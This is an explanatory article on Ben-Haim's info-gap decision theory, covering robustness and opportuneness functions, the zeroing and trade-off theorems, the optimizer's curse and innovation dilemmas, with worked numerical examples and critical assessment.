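# Info-gap decision theory: robust satisficing under severe uncertainty

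## Severe uncertainty and how an info-gap analysis works

Info-gap decision theory is a method of choosing between options when nobody can give trustworthy probabilities for the factors that determine their outcomes. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed it from the 1980s onwards, at first for problems of measurement and structural design. In *Uncertainty, Probability and Information-gaps*, Ben-Haim (2004) defines an information gap, or info-gap, as the disparity between what a decision maker knows and what they could know.

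The analyst begins with a best guess about the unknown quantity and a result that would be good enough. For each option, she works out how wrong the guess could be before the option might miss that result, then prefers the one that tolerates the largest error. Ben-Haim calls this robust satisficing. Researchers have applied it in engineering, biological conservation, medicine, economics, finance and homeland security, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. Critics say it is an old rule under a new name and relies too heavily on the guess.

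### Choosing without probabilities

The textbook way to make an uncertain choice is to list the possible outcomes, weight each by its probability, and take the option with the best average. This fails when the probabilities are unavailable. In December 2004 the World Health Organization, concerned about the spread of H5N1 bird flu, reported that experts' estimates of deaths in the next influenza pandemic ranged from 2 million to over 50 million, and that all of them had a scientific basis. A health minister could draw a probability curve over that range, but she would have little evidence for choosing it over a different curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*, uses the WHO statement to illustrate severe uncertainty, in which nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities to the possible outcomes. Research could not remove all of this uncertainty in time, because people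 act on what they know, and nobody today knows what they will discover tomorrow. Today's models of their future behaviour are therefore incomplete. Ben-Haim takes this argument from the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper.

Knightian uncertainty is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the decision maker has a probability distribution, from "true uncertainty", where there is "no objective measure of the probability". A casino faces risk, as does an insurer covering a hundred thousand similar houses. The founder of a firm in a new trade faces uncertainty because there is no record of similar cases. Ben-Haim offers info-gap theory as a way to quantify Knight's true uncertainty without assigning probabilities.

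One traditional way to handle ignorance is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. Ben-Haim works through a counterexample from John Maynard Keynes. If we know only that a material's density lies between 1 and 3 grams per cubic centimetre, equal chances over that range give a probability of 3/4 that the density is at least 1.5. But the volume of one gram must then lie between 1/3 and 1 cubic centimetre, and equal chances over that range give a probability of 1/2 that the volume is at most 2/3. These two probabilities should be equal, because a density of at least 1.5 is the same condition as a volume of at most 2/3. Ben-Haim concludes that ignorance is not probabilistic, but the example shows only that "equally likely" fails to pick out a single distribution. Someone with a reason to prefer one scale to the other avoids the contradiction.

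A distribution fitted to data can still be wrong in its tails, where catastrophes lie. Engineers commonly choose a form, such as the bell curve, and fit its mean and spread to observations, most of which are of ordinary events. Ben-Haim (1994), in *A Non-Probabilistic Concept of Reliability*, tries to measure the danger with the example of a pressurized tube whose designer wants it to burst with a probability of one in a million. He calculates that a disturbance in the tail of the pressure distribution, too small to notice, could make bursting ten times likelier. But his formula holds only if the bursting pressure lies below the point where the disturbance begins. He puts that point at 4 times the mean pressure, while a target of one in a million puts the bursting pressure at almost 14 times the mean, so with his numbers the disturbance makes practically no difference. The general point still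 holds. If the true distribution includes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a surge that bursts the tube, the mean and spread hardly change, but the probability of bursting rises from 1 in a million to 11 in a million.

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a decision rule that does not require probabilities over the possibilities. He was studying hypothesis tests in which the true distribution is known only to belong to some class. He remarked that in most applications one cannot even postulate a prior distribution over that class, and that where one might exist it is usually unknown. Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* summarizes the rule as minimizing the maximum of the risk function. For rewards instead of losses, the rule becomes maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Anyone who applies it must first decide which possibilities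 to include, because the worst outcome depends on that decision. If the set of possibilities is unbounded, there may be no worst outcome to compare.

Info-gap theory also draws on Herbert Simon, who in papers of 1955 and 1956 described people and organisms as "satisficing", or looking for a course of action that meets some minimum and stopping there. Simon's explanation was that agents have limited information and limited powers of calculation in a complicated environment. Ben-Haim also recommends satisficing, but for a different reason. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* contrasts it with outcome optimization, which means choosing the option with the best predicted outcome under the best available model. He argues that even an agent with unlimited computing power should hesitate to do this, because the model may be grievously wrong and ranking options by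 predicted outcome ignores how wrong it may be. He adds that many professed maximizers satisfice in practice. For example, a stockbroker who advertises that he maximizes his clients' wealth, then boasts at the end of the year of having beaten the other brokers, was really aiming to beat them.

### From shells and earthquakes to a theory of decision

Engineers had begun to describe uncertainty by sets well before Ben-Haim did. Rudolf Drenick and Masanobu Shinozuka represented the earthquake loads on a building by a set of possible ground motions, without assigning them probabilities. Fred Schweppe and Hans Witsenhausen did the same for the unknown inputs to control systems. Ben-Haim (1994), in *Convex Models of Uncertainty*, places his own work in this line. According to Technion's *Assay of Material*, he started with a problem he published on in 1985, which was how to measure the total quantity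 of a radioactive or toxic substance from the radiation outside, without knowing how the substance is distributed within the surrounding material. For example, lung tissue halves the intensity of the X-rays from plutonium dust in about a centimetre, so the same quantity of plutonium can give readings that differ by orders of magnitude, depending on where the dust lies. Ben-Haim worked with the set of all spatial distributions that the dust might have.

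Ben-Haim and Elishakoff (1990) brought the approach into mechanics with *Convex Models of Uncertainty in Applied Mechanics*, which covers uncertain loads and imperfections of shape. Thin-walled shells show why designers wanted such a tool. Their shape makes them strong, as when a sheet of paper rolled into a cylinder carries several heavy books. Slight dents can take away most of that strength, and nobody knows beforehand where the dents will be. To verify a probability model of the dents, an engineer would have to measure many shells at great expense, but she can easily define the set of all shapes within a given tolerance of the design and compute the strength of the weakest. She then wants to know how large the tolerance can grow before the weakest shell loses more strength than she can accept, a question that already has the form of info-gap theory.

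Most sets of this kind are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set, so they are called "convex models". Ben-Haim suggests a reason: if large effects are averages of many small ones, the averages fill out a convex set as the number of small effects grows, whatever set the small ones come from. In 1996 he built a theory of mechanical reliability on these models. The theory's basic question, according to Technion's *Mechanical Reliability*, is how wrong the models and data can be while the design still meets its performance requirements. That question also applies outside mechanics, and Ben-Haim (2001) extended it to economics, medicine, environmental management and decisions in general in *Information Gap Decision Theory*. A second edition followed in 2006.

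### The three ingredients

An info-gap analysis needs a model of outcomes, an info-gap model of the analyst's ignorance, and a requirement.

The model of outcomes is a function R(q, u), the reward from option q if the unknown quantity turns out to be u. The unknown may be a number, a list of future prices, a curve such as the force of an earthquake over time, or even a probability distribution that the analyst does not trust. The analyst's best guess at u is called the nominal estimate, written ũ.

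The info-gap model is a family of sets U(h), one for each number h from zero upwards. Each set contains the values of u that are possible if the truth lies no further than h from the estimate. The family satisfies two axioms. *Nesting* means that every member of U(h) also belongs to U(h′) whenever h′ is larger than h. *Contraction* means that U(0) contains only the nominal estimate. The number h is called the horizon of uncertainty, and the analyst does not know its true size. She therefore knows neither which member of a given set is the true one nor how large a set she would need to be sure of including it. Ben-Haim (1999), in *Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty*, compares the set to a balloon that swells and shrinks around its centre. He adds two more axioms, that the set keeps its shape when the estimate moves and that it grows in proportion to h. Both are common in practice, and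 his later work treats them as optional.

For a single number the usual form is an interval:

U(h) = { u : |u − ũ| ≤ s·h }

Here s is an error weight, which expresses how error-prone the estimate is compared with others. For a curve, s becomes a second curve, an envelope. If a beam can have warped only between two points, the envelope is zero everywhere else. The fractional-error form takes the size of the estimate itself as the weight:

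U(h) = { u : |u − ũ| / |ũ| ≤ h }

At h = 0.2 the truth lies within 20 per cent of the estimate. Ben-Haim uses this form for the rate at which a river rids itself of toxic waste, a process that depends on temperature, concentration and much else, and for which an accurate model would cost a great deal. Where several unknowns vary together, an ellipsoid is often more apt:

U(h) = { u : (u − ũ)ᵀ W (u − ũ) ≤ h² }

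The matrix W sets the shape of the ellipsoid. A large diagonal entry means that a quantity tends to stay close to its estimate, and off-diagonal entries tilt the ellipsoid to allow for quantities that rise and fall together. Ben-Haim's rule for choosing among such forms is to take the smallest or strictest family of sets consistent with the prior information. The analyst attaches no likelihood to the members of the sets, so everything she knows about her possible errors goes into the shape of the sets.

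Ben-Haim proves that h cannot be a probability for any family that has, at every horizon, arbitrarily many sets that do not overlap. Ellipsoids meet that condition, and so do intervals with a fixed error weight. Suppose that the probability of a set depended only on its size, wherever its centre lay. Any number n of equal intervals fit side by side along a line. If each had probability p, their total probability np could not exceed 1, so p would be at most 1/n for every n and therefore zero. Every interval would then have probability zero, although together the intervals cover the whole line. The proof does not cover the fractional-error form, whose sets all contain zero once h reaches 1 and therefore overlap wherever their centres lie. It also does not rule out attaching a probability to each set around one fixed estimate.

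The last ingredient is the requirement, the outcome that counts as good enough. Sometimes another party sets it, as when a regulator insists on a failure probability below one in a million per year. Sometimes the chooser discovers it on reflection. A firm's owner who talks of making the firm last as long as possible may find that another forty years would satisfy him. Decision makers usually try several values and see what they would have to give up for each, and Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, does not expect them to fix the requirement irrevocably before the analysis.

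### Robustness

With these ingredients in place, the robustness of option q at requirement r is

ĥ(q, r) = max { h : min R(q, u) over all u in U(h) ≥ r }

The robustness of an option is the greatest horizon of uncertainty h up to which the option's least possible reward still meets the requirement r. To compute it, the analyst finds the least reward in U(h) for a fixed h, then increases h until that least reward falls to r. If the option misses the requirement even at h = 0, its robustness is zero by convention. For losses, the analyst finds the greatest loss and requires it to stay at or below r. More robustness is better, and a robust satisficer chooses the option that has the most.

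Suppose an analyst must choose between two options. A is new and promising, with an estimated reward of 10, but the estimate is unreliable, so the analyst gives it an error weight of 4. B is familiar, with an estimated reward of 7 and an error weight of 1. The unknown quantities are the rewards themselves, so the model of outcomes is trivial and the interval form is sufficient. At horizon h, A may yield anything from 10 − 4h to 10 + 4h, and B anything from 7 − h to 7 + h. An outcome optimizer ignores the weights, compares 10 with 7, and chooses A.

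The least reward from A meets a requirement r as long as 10 − 4h ≥ r, and the least reward from B does so as long as 7 − h ≥ r. Hence

robustness of A = (10 − r)/4

robustness of B = 7 − r

and either is zero where the formula would go negative. If the chooser needs 4, A has a robustness of 1.5 and B of 3, and robust satisficing favours B. If she needs 8, A has a robustness of 0.5. B, whose estimate of 7 falls short before any error enters, has none, so she should take A. The ranking depends on what she needs, and Ben-Haim regards this as a general property of decisions under uncertainty.

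At a requirement of 4, A's reward can fall 6 below its estimate before A fails, while B's can fall only 3. B still has the higher robustness, 3 against 1.5, because the analyst judged A's estimate to be four times as error-prone as B's, and the horizon h measures errors in multiples of those weights. If she had given B a weight of 2, its robustness would be 3/2 = 1.5 and the two options would tie. Because the calculation uses no probabilities, B's higher robustness does not mean that it is twice as likely to succeed as A, or even more likely to succeed at all.

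The same recipe handles several unknowns at once. Ben-Haim considers an investor who divides a budget among assets whose future values lie in an ellipsoid around their estimates. The least value of a portfolio q at horizon h is qᵀũ − h√(qᵀW⁻¹q), and setting this equal to the requirement gives

robustness = (qᵀũ − r) / √(qᵀW⁻¹q)

The numerator is the margin by which the predicted value exceeds the requirement. The denominator measures how strongly errors in the estimates affect this portfolio, and it plays the same role as the weight 4 in option A. When all the assets have the same estimated value and W is diagonal, the most robust portfolio allocates money to each asset in proportion to its entry in W, so steadier assets get more.

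Suppose an investor has 100 to spend on two assets, each with an estimated future value of 1.10 per unit spent, and requires at least her 100 back. The first asset is steadier, with an entry of 4 in W against 1 for the second. If she puts everything into the first, her robustness is 10/50 = 0.2. Ben-Haim's proportions, 80 and 20, raise it to about 0.22. Diversifying helps here because an ellipsoid excludes the case in which both assets do their worst together. Separate intervals with the same half-widths, h/2 and h, allow that case. The robustness of the 80–20 split then falls to about 0.17, and she does best to put all 100 into the steadier asset. The analyst's choice of shape, made before any calculation, can therefore determine whether she diversifies.

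### Opportuneness

Errors can also be lucky. A second function measures how near an option stands to a windfall, a reward t well above the requirement that the chooser would be delighted to get but does not need:

opportuneness(q, t) = min { h : max R(q, u) over all u in U(h) ≥ t }

The opportuneness function gives the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which the windfall becomes possible. A low value is good, since a small departure from the estimate could then be enough to reach the windfall. If no horizon makes the windfall possible, the value is infinite. Robustness requires every possibility in U(h) to meet the requirement, while opportuneness needs only one that reaches the windfall. Robustness up to some horizon therefore guarantees that the requirement is met if the truth lies within that horizon, but opportuneness does not guarantee the windfall.

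Suppose the person choosing between A and B hopes for 12. A can reach it once 10 + 4h ≥ 12, which happens at h = 0.5, while B needs 7 + h ≥ 12, which happens only at h = 5. A is much more opportune, partly because of its higher estimate and partly because of the large error weight that reduced its robustness. If she needs 8, she faces no conflict, because A is both more robust and more opportune. If she needs only 4, B is more robust but A is more opportune, and the theory gives no rate for trading one against the other. Ben-Haim thinks most decision makers will settle such cases by robustness and then use opportuneness for fine-tuning.

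## Ben-Haim's case for robust satisficing

Ben-Haim starts from the claim that every decision relies on a model of the world, and that every model is wrong somewhere, by an amount nobody knows. He uses "model" broadly, to include equations, data sets and mental pictures. A model that fits past observations may still be wrong about the future, which he illustrates with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. All the emeralds examined so far were green. This fits the rule that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the rule that they are green up to today and blue from tomorrow. Nobody expects blue emeralds, but the observations alone do not exclude them. When people introduce a new species into an ecosystem, they may have little except past observations to go on, and several models can fit those observations but predict different outcomes.

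Ben-Haim argues against giving up on models, quoting John Locke's remark about the man who will not use his legs because he has no wings. He recommends that analysts keep the best model they have and ask how wrong it can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Suppose the best forecast for a coastal town is that the sea will rise 10 centimetres over the century, and the town's wall can cope with a rise of 25. The sea could rise two and a half times as much as forecast before the town floods. An engineer can work this out without knowing how likely such an error is. Ben-Haim leaves it to her to judge whether the margin is large enough.

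Ben-Haim's objection still applies if a probability distribution replaces the forecast, because a distribution is also a model and can be wrong in its tails. In his terms, choosing the option with the best average under that distribution is still outcome optimization. His argument may be too broad, because Goodman's puzzle applies to every inference from experience, including the analyst's judgement that one estimate is four times as error-prone as another. Ben-Haim replies, as Locke did, that people have to trust some of their beliefs to act at all.

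### The trade-off and zeroing theorems

Two theorems about the robustness function make up the formal part of the case. Ben-Haim states them for losses. For rewards, the trade-off theorem is that a stricter requirement never has more robustness:

if r′ > r, then ĥ(q, r′) ≤ ĥ(q, r)

To prove this, let m(h) be the least reward that option q can yield at horizon h. If h is safe for the stricter requirement r′, then m(h) ≥ r′ > r, so h is also safe for r. The greatest horizon that is safe for r is therefore at least as large as the greatest that is safe for r′.

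Ben-Haim describes the theorem as an immediate consequence of nesting, but the inequality would hold for any family of sets, nested or not. Nesting matters to the meaning of robustness because it makes every horizon below the robustness safe too. A larger set contains every bad case in a smaller one, so m(h) can only fall or stay level as h grows. Without nesting, an option could pass at a horizon of 3 and fail at a horizon of 2.

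A's robustness is (10 − r)/4 and B's is 7 − r, so gaining one more unit of robustness means lowering the requirement r by 4 with A but only by 1 with B.

The zeroing theorem is that an option has no robustness for a requirement equal to its own predicted outcome:

if r = R(q, ũ), then ĥ(q, r) = 0

At h = 0 the set contains only the nominal estimate, so m(0) = R(q, ũ) = r and the option just meets the requirement. If the set at every larger horizon includes a possibility with a lower reward than the estimate, m(h) is below r for every positive h, so no horizon above zero is safe. For example, A's least reward is 10 − 4h, which is below 10 for every positive h.

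The proof depends on a condition that can fail. Ben-Haim calls it non-satiation and states in a footnote that the loss can always get worse as the uncertainty increases. The theorem needs this only close to the estimate, where every positive horizon must include some outcome worse than the predicted one. For example, the manager of a theatre with 50 seats expects 80 people to want tickets at 10 pounds each, so she predicts takings of 500 pounds. If demand may differ from her estimate by a fraction h, it could fall to 80(1 − h), and the theatre still sells out until h exceeds 0.375. If she requires takings of 500 pounds, her requirement equals the predicted outcome, yet its robustness is 0.375 rather than zero.

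Zeroing also fails for an option whose value the analyst knows for certain, a case that Ben-Haim considers. If B were sure to pay 7, it would pay 7 at every horizon, and its robustness for a requirement of 7 would be unlimited. Zeroing can fail too when an outcome has a worst possible value by definition. A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, as Ben-Haim (2008) points out in *Info-Gap Economics*, so a prediction already at the bad end of that range cannot turn out worse.

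### Promises and choices

Ben-Haim concludes from zeroing that minimizing the loss "has zero robustness". In the chapter *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design: Why 'Good' is Preferable to 'Best'*, Ben-Haim (2005) argues that the design with the best predicted performance has no immunity to errors in the model, and that engineers should prefer one with somewhat worse predicted performance.

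But an option's robustness depends on the outcome required. A has zero robustness for someone who insists on 10, and a robustness of 1.5 for someone who needs 4. B has zero robustness for someone who insists on 7. Since the theorem applies to every option that meets its condition, it is a reason not to promise an option's predicted outcome, rather than a reason to reject the option with the best prediction. A manager who picks A and promises her board 10 will break her promise if the reward falls short by any amount, and so will a manager who picks B and promises 7. Zero robustness does not make a broken promise likely, though. If A's errors are as often upward as downward, A yields at least 10 half the time.

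Ben-Haim's own example of a cantilever, a beam fixed to a wall at one end, supports this reading. The designer has a fixed mass of material and an estimate of the load, which she assumes is uniform along the beam. She wants to minimise the greatest stress in the beam. The best shape is a straight taper, thickest at the wall and thinning evenly to nothing at the free end, because it makes the stress the same everywhere. Ben-Haim then lets the load at each point differ from the estimate by up to h and calculates the robustness of every shape. The straight taper is also the most robust, whatever stress limit the designer sets. If she sets the limit at the taper's stress under the estimated load, its robustness is zero. If she accepts a limit 20 per cent higher, the taper tolerates a load 20 per cent above the estimate.

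She could instead keep the strict limit and add material. Ben-Haim thickens the beam by the same amount everywhere, and by his formula a 20 per cent margin on the load then requires about 19 per cent more mass. Scaling up the taper in proportion gives the same margin with less than 10 per cent more mass, and the scaled-up taper is again the shape with the best predicted performance for its mass. In this example the designer gains robustness by relaxing her limit or using more material, never by moving to a shape that performs worse on the estimated load at the same mass.

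Zeroing restricts which requirements make sense. If the chooser requires the best predicted outcome, no option has any robustness and the method cannot rank them. At a requirement of 10, both A and B have zero robustness. At 9, A has a robustness of 0.25 and B still has none, so the robust satisficer chooses A, as the outcome optimizer does. She prefers B at 4, so the robustness curves of the two options cross somewhere between 4 and 9.

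### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimate on a list tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their examples in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The simplest has two options of equal true value. Suppose that both are worth 10, and that the estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of the other. The higher estimate is 12 unless both are 8, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 11. An analyst who always takes the option with the higher estimate therefore expects 11 on average and gets 10.

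The general proof is short. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(i) − truth(i) ≥ estimate(i) − truth(j) ≥ estimate(j) − truth(j)

The left inequality holds because j is truly at least as good as i, and the right one holds because i's estimate is at least as high as j's. Each estimate is correct on average, so the last difference averages zero. The first difference, which is the analyst's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

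The disappointment grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler found that when all options have the same true value and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the true values differ. With three options, it is 0.22 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.05 if they are two apart. Errors that go in the same direction also reduce it. In the two-option example, the disappointment would vanish if the estimates were always both high or both low.

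When all the estimates are equally noisy, the curse makes the forecast too high but doesn't affect the choice. The analyst who expects 11 and gets 10 loses nothing by her choice, because the other option was also worth 10. When some estimates are noisier than others, the choice suffers too, because a noisier estimate is more likely to come out on top by luck.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst combines each estimate with what she believed about the options beforehand, giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose she thinks that options of this kind are worth about 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and treats the error weights 4 and 1 as the standard deviations of her estimates of A and B. With normal distributions, A falls from 10 to 6 and B from 7 to 6.6, so she chooses B. If she thinks that such options vary more, with a standard deviation of 4, A falls only to 7.5 and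 B to about 6.9, so she chooses A. Ben-Haim accepts that the remedy removes the curse, but objects that under severe uncertainty she has nowhere to get these distributions, and in this example her choice depends on them.

In his lecture slides *The Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2024) leaves the estimates as they are and advises the chooser not to aim at them. The numerator in the robustness formula for A and B is the gap between the estimate and the requirement. He interprets this gap as regret, the disappointment the chooser would feel if the option yielded only what she requires. A chooser who is not prepared for any disappointment has no robustness, as the zeroing theorem states.

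This keeps her from relying on the highest estimate, and where error weights differ, dividing by them penalizes noisy estimates, which are more likely to be high by luck. But it does not remove the curse. If all the error weights are equal, the most robust option is the one with the highest estimate, so the robust satisficer makes the same choice as the outcome optimizer. She will also overstate that option's robustness. In Smith and Winkler's example, with error weights of 1 and a requirement well below the estimates, the overstatement averages 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. The formula does not correct for this, because an option's robustness depends only on its own estimate, its own error weight and the requirement, not on the number of options compared. An analyst with a long list would have to allow for the curse herself, by lowering the requirement or demanding a wider margin.

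### A norm of rational choice

Simon offered satisficing as a compromise for people who cannot calculate well enough to maximize. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue that robust satisficing is the right standard even for an ideal reasoner when nobody can meaningfully specify the probabilities. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, cite that paper for the philosophical idea behind a new optimization model.

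Researchers on decision making distinguish a normative account, which sets the standard for how people should decide, from a prescriptive one, which offers procedures that bring people with limited time and brainpower closer to that standard. Psychologists who catalogue human errors usually take expected utility as the standard, meaning the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. Schwartz and colleagues dispute this standard, arguing that someone who lacks the probabilities could not calculate expected utility even with more brainpower. They do not claim that people already choose by robust satisficing.

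Their main example is a student choosing between colleges. She could score each college on everything that matters to her, weight each score by its importance and pick the highest total. But she may misjudge the biology department or lose interest in biology, and she cannot know how it will feel to study there. Other things will also affect her experience, such as whether she gets on with her roommate, and she cannot list them all. A robust satisficer instead asks what would count as a good enough college experience, and which college would provide it under the widest range of circumstances. Suppose Brown has three biologists in her field and Swarthmore has one. If one leaves Brown, she still has two to study with. If her interests change, Brown also has strong programmes in music and molecular biology. Schwartz and colleagues maintain that she can rank Brown as more robust without judging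 any probabilities.

The comparison is persuasive partly because readers assume that professors at the two colleges are about equally likely to leave. If all three of Brown's biologists were close to retirement, counting them would mislead her. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) consider whether robust satisficing seems plausible because of unstated assumptions about probability like this one.

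A defender of expected utility can also reply that people who value safety should include it in what they maximize. Schwartz and colleagues answer that the enlarged utility function again depends on a best model, for example of how much investment returns vary, and that this model may be wrong too. They would set a good enough level for the enlarged function and maximize robustness to errors in the model. They deny that this leads to an infinite regress, because the chooser stops after one round if she is willing to judge what she knows and what she does not. But a Bayesian who is willing to make such judgements can likewise stop at her prior distribution, and the dispute then returns to whether she has grounds to trust it.

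For Schwartz and colleagues, robust satisficing is a norm only where nobody could find out the probabilities. If the student could find them out but it would take too much time and trouble, robust satisficing is only a shortcut for her. They acknowledge that this line is hard to draw and that people can disagree about which side a decision falls on. Even a throw of dice, they say, is uncertain in their radical sense if examined closely enough, since the dice may be flawed or someone near the table may sneeze.

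They nevertheless extend the norm to some decisions where probabilities exist. Several excellent colleges may be so close in expected quality that no available information can separate them, which decision analysts call a flat maximum. The colleges may still differ a good deal in how well they would serve the student if things went wrong, so robustness gives her a reason to choose one when their expected utilities are nearly equal. Similarly, someone saving for retirement might want to know which investments would give her a million dollars under the widest range of conditions, and these may well differ from the portfolio with the highest expected return.

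The argument is stronger against expected utility than for robust satisficing. If the probabilities are meaningless, nobody can maximize expected utility, but maximin does not need probabilities either. Schwartz and colleagues give two reasons for preferring robust satisficing to maximin. The chooser sometimes cannot specify the worst outcome, and even when she can, she wants a good enough result across many possible circumstances, while maximin protects her against the worst of them. They also grant that she is still maximizing something, namely her confidence that the outcome will be good enough.

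## Crossing robustness curves and reversed preferences

Under robust satisficing, someone who needs a reward of 9 should choose A and someone who needs 4 should choose B. To find where the preference changes, draw both options on one graph, with the requirement along the bottom and the robustness up the side. By the zeroing theorem, each option's line starts on the bottom axis at its own estimate, A's at 10 and B's at 7. Both lines rise to the left, B's four times as steeply as A's. The lines cross where

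(10 − r)/4 = 7 − r

which gives a requirement of 6, where both options have a robustness of 1. To the right of the crossing A's line is higher, and to the left B's is. At a requirement of 6.5, A has a robustness of 0.875 and B of 0.5. At 5, A has 1.25 and B has 2.

Ben-Haim calls this change a preference reversal, a term from psychology for choosing one of two bets but putting a higher price on the other. People who do this seem to contradict themselves, but the robust satisficer does not, because her preference changes only when her needs do. An outcome optimizer would choose A regardless of her needs.

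### When the curves cross

Suppose one option has an estimated reward a and error weight s, and the other has a lower estimate b and error weight t. Their lines meet at a robustness of

h = (a − b)/(s − t)

For A and B this is (10 − 7)/(4 − 1) = 1. The result is positive only if s is larger than t, so the lines cross above the axis only if the option with the better estimate is also more error-prone. Ben-Haim proves this for outcomes that depend linearly on the unknown quantities.

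If A and B both had an error weight of 1, their lines would be parallel, and A would be more robust at every requirement below 10. If A had the smaller weight, its lead would grow as the requirement fell. In both cases robust satisficing and outcome optimization agree at every requirement that either option can meet. Even when the lines cross, they may do so at a requirement too low to matter. With a weight of 1.2 for A and 1 for B, they meet at a robustness of 15 and a requirement of −8. A chooser who could never accept a loss of 8 should take A.

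Whether robustness curves cross can also depend on whether the requirement is a ceiling or a floor. Suppose that 10 and 7 are costs that must stay under a ceiling. B is now both cheaper and steadier, so it is more robust at every ceiling above 7. Ben-Haim finds the same pattern in a simple model of a central bank controlling the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce. If the robustness curves of two policies cross when the bank sets a ceiling on the gap, they do not cross at any positive robustness when it sets a floor. The bank's choice of policy can therefore depend on whether it is more worried about the gap being too high or too low.

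Ben-Haim warns that a small shift in the requirement can cause a large and sudden change of policy, because the options whose curves cross may be very different. Near the crossing, picking the wrong option loses little robustness. At a requirement of 6.1, for example, A's robustness is 0.975 and B's is 0.9. But the options still differ in how much they could yield, which at a horizon of 1 is as much as 14 for A and no more than 8 for B.

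### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim mainly uses crossing curves to analyse what he calls the innovation dilemma, a choice between a new option that looks better and a familiar one that is better understood. *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim 2019) attributes the difficulty to timing, since people will understand the innovation better tomorrow but must decide today. A health ministry faces this dilemma when it considers a new immunization programme whose side effects are uncertain. Ben-Haim also gives Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's 1977 journey to Jerusalem as an example, since it was a bold alternative to the usual cycle of diplomacy and war.

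He rejects both "always try to improve" and "if it's working, don't fix it" as general rules. People should change current practice if it clearly fails to meet the need, and they have no reason to change it if it clearly meets the need. In less clear cases, he compares how robust the two options are for the outcome people need. If A is the innovation and B the established method, a chooser who needs more than 6 should innovate.

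*The Innovation Dilemma* (Ben-Haim, 2017) considers a poor farming region that needs 1,171 kilograms of wheat per hectare to survive. Traditional methods are known to reach this yield with a probability of 0.95, so the crop fails about once in 20 years. With new strains, fertilizers and machinery, the estimated probability is 0.9967, or one failure in 303 years. But this estimate depends on the tail of the distribution, where the rare bad harvests lie, and planners know little about it. If the region sets a required probability of survival, the traditional method has unlimited robustness for any requirement up to 0.95 and none above it. The new method's robustness declines gradually as the requirement rises and reaches zero at 0.9967. A region that requires more than 0.95 should therefore adopt the new method, and one that can accept 0.95 should keep the old one.

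The second half of this advice is hard to accept. The new method's failure rate would have to be 15 times the estimate before it did worse than the old one. A planner who found such a large error hard to believe would still have to keep the old method if her requirement was 0.95, because unlimited robustness ranks above any finite amount. If harvests are independent, the old method would give the region an 87 per cent chance of at least one crop failure in 40 years. Part of the problem is that Ben-Haim treats the 0.95 as certain, although he argues elsewhere that every model is wrong somewhere. If the planner allowed for some error in it, the old method would have limited robustness too, and the new method could be more robust at a requirement of 0.95 or somewhat below.

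An innovation dilemma need not involve anything new. *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) gives the example of a hole drilled in a plate under load, which concentrates the stress at its edge. The engineer's best estimate is that an unpolished hole is a perfect circle, which doubles the stress, but the drill may leave fine blemishes that raise it further. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, with an estimated stress factor of 2.9. The two robustness curves cross at a factor of 3.3, so she should polish the hole only if she can accept a factor above that. Ben-Haim treats the unpolished hole as the innovation, although it takes less work, because it has the better estimate and the larger possible errors.

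Sometimes a chooser can avoid the dilemma by combining the options. For a village where girls carry water by hand, Ben-Haim recommends introducing a pump but keeping the old supply during a transition period. As with the investor's two assets, whether a combination is more robust depends on the shape of the info-gap model. Suppose the chooser puts half her money into A and half into B, which gives an estimated reward of 8.5. With separate intervals, the error weight is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The mixture's line passes through the point where the other two cross and lies between them everywhere else, so the mixture is never the single most robust choice. With an ellipsoid, the weight falls to about 2.06, and at a requirement of 6 the mixture has a robustness of about 1.21, compared with 1 for both A and B.

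### Ellsberg's urns

Ben-Haim also uses crossing curves to explain how people behave. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that conflicts with expected utility. In the version Ben-Haim uses, one urn contains 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another contains 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. A participant chooses an urn to draw from and wins 1,000 dollars if the ball is black. Most people choose the urn with known proportions. When the prize is instead for drawing a white ball, most still choose that urn.

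If a participant prefers the known urn when black wins because she thinks the unknown urn has fewer than 51 black balls, she must also think it has more than 49 white ones. She should then choose the unknown urn when white wins. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn makes the known urn the better bet both times.

Ben-Haim supposes instead that the participant wants her expected utility to reach some minimum. Because losing is worth nothing to her, this amounts to requiring a least chance of winning, c. Suppose she guesses that half the balls in the unknown urn are white, and that this guess may be wrong by a fraction h. Her chance of winning from the unknown urn, whichever colour she needs, could then be as low as 0.5(1 − h). Setting this equal to c gives

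robustness of the unknown urn = 1 − 2c

If she requires a chance of 0.4, for example, the unknown urn has a robustness of 0.2. The known urn has unlimited robustness up to its exact chance of winning and none above it. When black wins, that chance is 0.51, and the unknown urn has no robustness at requirements of 0.50 or more, so the curves do not cross and she should choose the known urn at every requirement that either urn can meet. When white wins, the known urn's chance is 0.49, and the unknown urn is more robust only for requirements between 0.49 and 0.50. Unless her requirement is in that range, she should choose the known urn both times, as most people do.

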